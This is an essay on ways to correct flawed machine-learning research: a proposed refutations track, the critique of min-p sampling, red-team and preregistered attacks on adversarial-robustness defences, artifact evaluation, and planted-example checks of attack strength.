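In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that conferences need a way to correct flawed papers. A journal can attach a correction to a paper or retract it, but the largest machine-learning conferences have no editors with that power and cannot make authors withdraw papers. Schaeffer and colleagues do not expect better reviewing to solve the problem. Submissions to NeurIPS grew about tenfold in less than a decade, to over 27,000 in 2025, and proving that a paper has a deep flaw usually takes more time than a reviewer has.

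Critics can publish elsewhere, but they reach fewer readers. In 2019 the online journal Distill published a critique of a well-known paper on why adversarial examples exist, and the critique has 2% as many citations as the paper.

The proposed track would accept papers that correct misleading, wrong or possibly fraudulent claims in influential machine-learning publications, including the critics' own. A submission could show that an experiment does not reproduce, or that it reproduces perfectly but does not support the conclusion. Many broken defences would be of the second kind, because rerunning the original weak attack gives the published figure.

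The conference would recruit reviewers through its normal process but give them separate criteria. They would ask whether the critique is correct, whether it concerns a central claim, whether it is constructive, and how much it changes what the field believes. Reviewing might not be anonymous, since the evidence can include public exchanges between critics and authors.

The criticised authors could reply, as in journals that print comments with responses, possibly over several rounds. Schaeffer and colleagues also want to invite them to take part in reviewing the critique "in a unique capacity", but do not specify whether they could vote on it. The conference would link the critique to the original paper. A reader who found Sabre through its index entry would have needed such a link to find the critique of it.

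Conferences already accept some refutations as ordinary papers. The 2018 audit appeared at ICML and the re-evaluation of TAR at ICLR, but both contained lessons beyond the failure of particular defences. A critique without a new technique is harder to publish, partly because reviewers often do not care about the paper it criticises.

### The min-p example

To show what a submission might look like, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined a paper unrelated to robustness. *Turning Up the Heat*, by Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, had proposed min-p, a way of choosing a language model's next word that discards every word whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely word's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the most likely word has a probability of 60%, min-p discards every word below 6%. *Turning Up the Heat* was the 18th highest-scoring submission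 to ICLR 2025 and was selected for a talk at the conference.

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that human judges consistently scored min-p above top-p, an older method. The critics found that the judges had also scored a third method, basic sampling, but that the paper had left out these scores, which made up a third of the total. They then separated the data that the paper had pooled for a single test. For the settings meant to give varied text, they made twelve comparisons, testing min-p against each of the other two methods on quality and diversity at three temperatures (a setting that controls randomness).

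Min-p was better at the usual 5% significance level in five of the twelve comparisons. But twelve independent tests of a method with no benefit would have a 46% chance of producing at least one such result by luck. The usual correction divides 5% by twelve, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0042. Only one comparison met it, with a p-value of 0.001. The next lowest p-value was 0.006.

This disproves the claim that min-p "consistently" helps, but the tests cannot establish the critics' further conclusion that min-p does not improve quality or diversity at all. Five results had p-values below 5%, when chance alone would produce about 0.6 on average, and an effect can be real even if the results fail a strict correction. A reviewer on the proposed track should ask the critics to conclude only that min-p does not help consistently.

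The critics' other experiments support the broader conclusion more strongly. In one of the original comparisons, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as basic sampling. If two methods are equally good and their scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of one point, the best of twenty settings for one will on average beat the best of two for the other by about 1.3 points. When the critics gave every method the same number of settings on a set of mathematics problems, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. Defence papers have a similar fault when their authors tune the defence thoroughly but barely tune the attack.

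In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer describes how the authors responded. They objected that the critics had used the wrong prompt format for most models, a format the critics had copied from the authors' own notebook. A second run with the right format gave nearly the same results, though min-p now led on two models. The authors also ran a new study with human judges, added the missing scores, and withdrew a claim that 54,000 software projects used min-p, a figure they got by searching for the term. They changed the paper after the reviewers had finished, so nobody reviewed the changes. This is the critics' account, and a formal right of reply would have put the authors' version beside it.

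The mathematics experiments took about 6,000 hours of processor time. The critics are also the proposal's first three authors, so they had a reason to choose a striking case.

### What conferences had adopted by October 2026

NeurIPS published the proposal as a position paper in 2025, but no major machine-learning conference appears to have opened a refutations track since. The nearest equivalent is an experiment at NeurIPS 2026. According to its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the conference is adopting the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at ICLR in 2018, as an official track. Authors must first get their study accepted by the journal TMLR. They then present it at NeurIPS, but it does not appear in the conference proceedings.

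NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* suits robustness research better than the proposed track in one respect, because it invites studies that confirm a result as well as those that fail to reproduce it. A team that spent two months failing to break a defence could submit its work, which would have no obvious place in a track for refutations. But the call mentions neither a link from the original paper nor a reply by its authors, and it covers only papers published since 2025, which would include TAR but exclude Sabre. NeurIPS planned to notify authors on 7 October 2026, so the track has no record yet.

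NeurIPS has also renamed its datasets track and now invites audits and stress tests of earlier evaluations, including negative results. A paper explaining why a defence's test went wrong would fit there. In software engineering, the 2027 conference on program comprehension, ICPC, goes a little further. Its track for replications and negative results also lets authors describe the failed attempts that preceded a published solution. A similar track could let defenders report the versions of a defence that failed in the laboratory, so that other teams could avoid rebuilding them.

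### Paid critics before acceptance

Daniël Lakens, a psychologist at Eindhoven University of Technology, argued in *Nature* in 2020 that scientists should appoint a red team to criticise their own projects. He wanted outsiders to examine every phase of a project and perhaps be paid for each error they found, as hackers are for reporting software bugs, according to the university's news site, Cursor. His group recruited five people of different backgrounds to test the idea on one study. Lakens and Tiokhin (2020), in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*, call this a feasibility study of whether paying people to find errors is worthwhile. *Get your research project reviewed by the red team* (2020), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, welcomed the idea as better than traditional peer review and suggested it could grow. An article reposted on Slashdot in July 2020 suggested that journals could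 recruit such teams themselves.

A conference could apply the idea to defences roughly as follows. The authors deposit their code, trained model and threat model. The programme chairs assign an attacker, who has full white-box access and a fixed number of hours. The attacker reports the lowest robust accuracy reached and how they spent the hours. The authors check the attack and report what they find, and the reviewers see both reports.

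Lakens's payment per error would need to change. An attacker paid only for breaks would hurry through the strong defences, so the conference would learn least about the papers it most wanted to accept. Paying attackers by the hour, perhaps with a small bonus for a break, would give them a reason to report failed attacks. The choice of attacker also matters more than in psychology, because testing a defence takes experience with adaptive attacks, whereas five careful readers can find many kinds of mistake in a psychology paper.

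The main obstacle is the supply of expert hours. Taking 75 submitted defences, the middle of Carlini's range of 50 to 100, and 20 hours for each, one conference needs

$$75\times 20 = 1{,}500\ \text{hours},$$

or sixty experts who each give 25 hours. At an assumed \$100 an hour, that costs \$150,000. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together would need 4,500 hours a year. Assigning two attackers to every paper, so that one person's blind spot does not decide the result, would double these figures.

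Twenty hours per defence is also not much. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 bounty spent an estimated 4,720 hours on a single prototype, about three times the total this scheme would allow for all 75 defences. *AutoAdvExBench* reports that most published defences still did not run after several hours of work, so an attacker might spend most of the twenty hours trying to get a defence to run.

A conference could save hours by testing only the defences that its reviewers already want to accept. If that is a quarter of them, testing those 19 defences would take 380 hours. It could instead test one in five submissions at random, which would take 300 hours. Authors would not know in advance which submissions would be tested, so all of them would have more reason to test their own defences thoroughly.

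### Agreeing on the test beforehand

The *Red Teams* entry in FORRT's open-science glossary lists adversarial collaboration as a related practice. In this practice, researchers who disagree design a study together, settle beforehand which results would count against each side, and publish the outcome jointly.

Defenders and attackers could sign an agreement on the version of the defence, the attacker's knowledge, the limit on changes, the computing budget and the definition of a break. For Sabre, such an agreement would have settled, before anybody attacked the defence, whether the rounding step was part of it. The re-evaluation of TAR came fairly close to this, since the testers confirmed with the defenders that they had reproduced the method correctly, but the two sides published separately and the re-evaluation came only after the defence had appeared.

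Joint publication can give the attacker a reason to want the defence to succeed, if a paper reporting a successful defence is worth more to both sides than one reporting another failure. Defenders who can choose their attacker may also pick one who will go easy on them. Programme chairs could reduce both problems by matching attackers with defenders and promising publication whatever the result.

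Authors can register an attack plan without a partner. Before testing, they file a dated statement that lists the attacks they will run, the number of steps, restarts and random seeds, and the rule for combining the results. If RepNoise's developers had committed to reporting the worst result of five seeds, they could not have relied on a single order of examples. A plan for the min-p study would have named both older methods, so readers would have been able to see if one was dropped.

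Adaptive attacks are hard to plan in advance, because a good attacker changes the attack after seeing why it failed. The plan should therefore set a minimum, and the authors should be free to add stronger attacks and report them separately. Readers cannot tell from the plan whether the planned attacks are strong enough.

### Running the authors' code

In an artifact evaluation, a committee obtains the code and data behind an accepted paper and runs them to check that they produce the published results. Computer-security and software conferences often give badges to papers that pass. The work requires patience and computing power but little experience of attacks, so graduate students can do it. The committee could keep a frozen copy of the code in Software Heritage, which gives each version a permanent identifier. The NeurIPS reproducibility track already asks authors to archive their code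 there.

Coding agents could take over some of this work. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people used agents over 19 days to check claims from 2,226 papers accepted at ICML 2026. An automated judge found at least one falsified or contested claim in 23% of the papers. But independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a person still has to examine each flagged claim before anyone accuses an author.

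Artifact evaluation catches missing components, wrong tables, and figures that nobody can regenerate. It does little to catch weak attacks, and Sabre's original code might well have earned an artifact badge.

### Planting adversarial examples

Reviewers could also ask defenders to test whether the attack they used can find adversarial examples planted in a copy of the defended network. Roland Zimmermann, Wieland Brendel, Florian Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini described this check for weak attacks in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022).

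For each test picture $x$ and limit $\varepsilon$, the check works like this:

1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last, which turns the network's internal description of a picture into a class.
2. Make many random variants of $x$. Some have changes well inside the limit, and others have changes of exactly $\varepsilon$.
3. Train a new last layer to answer 0 for $x$ and the inner variants and 1 for those at the limit. If it can't separate the two groups perfectly, skip the picture.
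4. Run the authors' attack from $x$ on this new network and record whether it finds a picture within the limit that gets the answer 1.
5. Try about as many random changes as the attack had steps, and record whether any of them succeeds.

Every variant made at the limit is now an adversarial example for $x$, because the change is allowed and turns a 0 into a 1. The new network keeps most of the old one, including whatever might be masking its gradient.

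Suppose the limit is 8/255 and the inner variants stay below 4/255. Out of 200 pictures, the new layer separates the groups for 190. The authors' attack finds a planted example for 152 of these, a score of 0.80, while random changes succeed for 38, or 0.20. The attack does much better than chance, but it missed known adversarial examples for the other 38 pictures and fails because its score is below the pass mark of 0.95 that Zimmermann and colleagues set.

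The number of pictures matters when an attack's success rate is near the pass mark. An attack that finds 90% of planted examples in the long run has about an 11% chance of passing on 50 pictures, where it needs 48 successes. On 500 pictures, it would almost never pass.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the check to thirteen published defences, two of which nobody had yet broken. The original attacks on eleven of the defences failed the check, including those on the two unbroken ones. Sarkar and colleagues had reported 60.15% robust accuracy for one of these two, using an attack that scored 0.04 on the check. The low score led the testers to an error in the evaluation code, which let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After they fixed the error and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 and reduced robust accuracy to 1% or less.

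The other unbroken defence, by Yang and colleagues, added a detector, so an attack has to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier. The testers ran the check twice, first planting examples that the detector accepts, then reversing the goal and planting examples that it rejects. An attack that doesn't account for the detector should struggle with at least one version. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 respectively. A new attack that did account for the detector scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

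Testing an attack on planted examples can indicate that it is unreliable, but the score cannot be used to correct a published figure, because planted examples may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sarkar's attack, for example, made the model fail on 39.85% of pictures, and dividing that by its score of 0.04 would mean that 996% of them were vulnerable.

The check also missed two bad evaluations. In one, by Sen and colleagues, the attack pushed pictures away from the model's own answer instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The check did not reveal this error because the network built for it makes no mistakes on the original pictures. In the other, random changes alone succeeded more than 75% of the time, which made the check too easy to reveal anything.

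Four of the thirteen improved attacks also failed the check, scoring below 0.95, even though they had broken a defence. Two of the four came from AutoAttack. These failures suggest that even stronger attacks exist. Zimmermann and colleagues did not sample defences at random, so the rate of eleven in thirteen can't be generalised to the field, but the check did find errors in two papers that no one had re-tested.

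The check would be useful in peer review mainly because a reviewer who has never written an attack can read the score. But authors run the check themselves and can adjust its difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, so a determined author could make it too easy. Reporting the success rate of random changes alongside the score guards against this. Defences with an unusual last stage, such as one that compares a picture with its nearest neighbours, need their own version of the check, which their authors would have to design.

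### Hostile and trivial refutations

A refutations track might reward people for picking fights. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that reviewers would reject personal attacks and minor complaints, and that disputes on social media already do more damage because nobody moderates them. Their own blog post shows why moderation would be needed. In it, they accuse three anonymous reviewers of a lack of effort and the min-p authors of violating norms, although in their proposal they ask critics to discuss the research and not the people.

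Strict standards could also exclude useful work. The proposal would judge critiques partly by how influential the criticised paper is and how much the critique changes the field's beliefs. A critique that breaks a little-known defence by deleting one line of code would score badly on both, but the paper's readers still need to know that the defence fails. A conference could attach a short note to the paper once somebody has checked the attack, and reserve full papers for results with wider lessons.

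Refutations can also be wrong. The proposal cites the faulty 2024 attack on a multi-resolution defence. The defenders would probably have caught the attack's oversized changes if they had been given time to run it before publication.

### Rivals and newcomers

Red-team review would give unpublished work to people who may be writing competing papers. An attacker could delay a rival's paper or borrow its ideas. The usual remedy is to exclude recent co-authors, colleagues and direct competitors, but so few people write strong attacks that strict rules might exclude nearly all of them. It would be more practical to let a rival attack and have a neutral person confirm that the attack respects the threat model. If a rival tries hard and fails, that is better evidence for the defence than a friend's failure would be. The report should include the attacker's name and connections.

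Extra requirements are also hardest to meet for people with little money or help. A large laboratory can assign an engineer to package the code and run every attack with five random seeds, while a student may have one graphics processor and little time before the deadline. A conference that wants more testing should therefore provide the computing time and start by requiring the least demanding checks.

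The present system also harms newcomers. Schaeffer writes that he began his career by failing to reproduce celebrated work, and that people took this as a sign of his incompetence. After he published a refutation, more than a dozen people told him privately that they had failed too. He was reluctant even to thank his helpers on the min-p critique by name, because criticising published work has such serious drawbacks and so little benefit. A track with recognised publications would at least make such criticism more rewarding.

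### Modest defences

Red-team review could discourage the honest, limited defences the field needs. Suppose an undefended model keeps 0% accuracy under attack, a paper claims 40% for its defence, and the appointed attacker lowers that to 30%. A conference that rejects every paper whose figure falls would lose this real improvement. It could instead accept the paper with the lower figure in the abstract, and the authors would then benefit from the attack. Attackers must also keep to the stated threat model, because breaking a defence with 10,000 queries does not disprove a claim that it stops an attacker with 100.

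Penalising false claims can also encourage authors to make vague ones. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Carlini's complaint that he could not write a paper claiming to break InstaHide, a method for hiding private training data, because its authors called it private without defining the word. Under a refutations track or a red team, a defence with a precise threat model would be an easier target than one without. Before assigning anyone to attack a defence, reviewers would therefore have to send back any paper that does not state who the attacker is, what the attacker may do and what result would prove the claim wrong.
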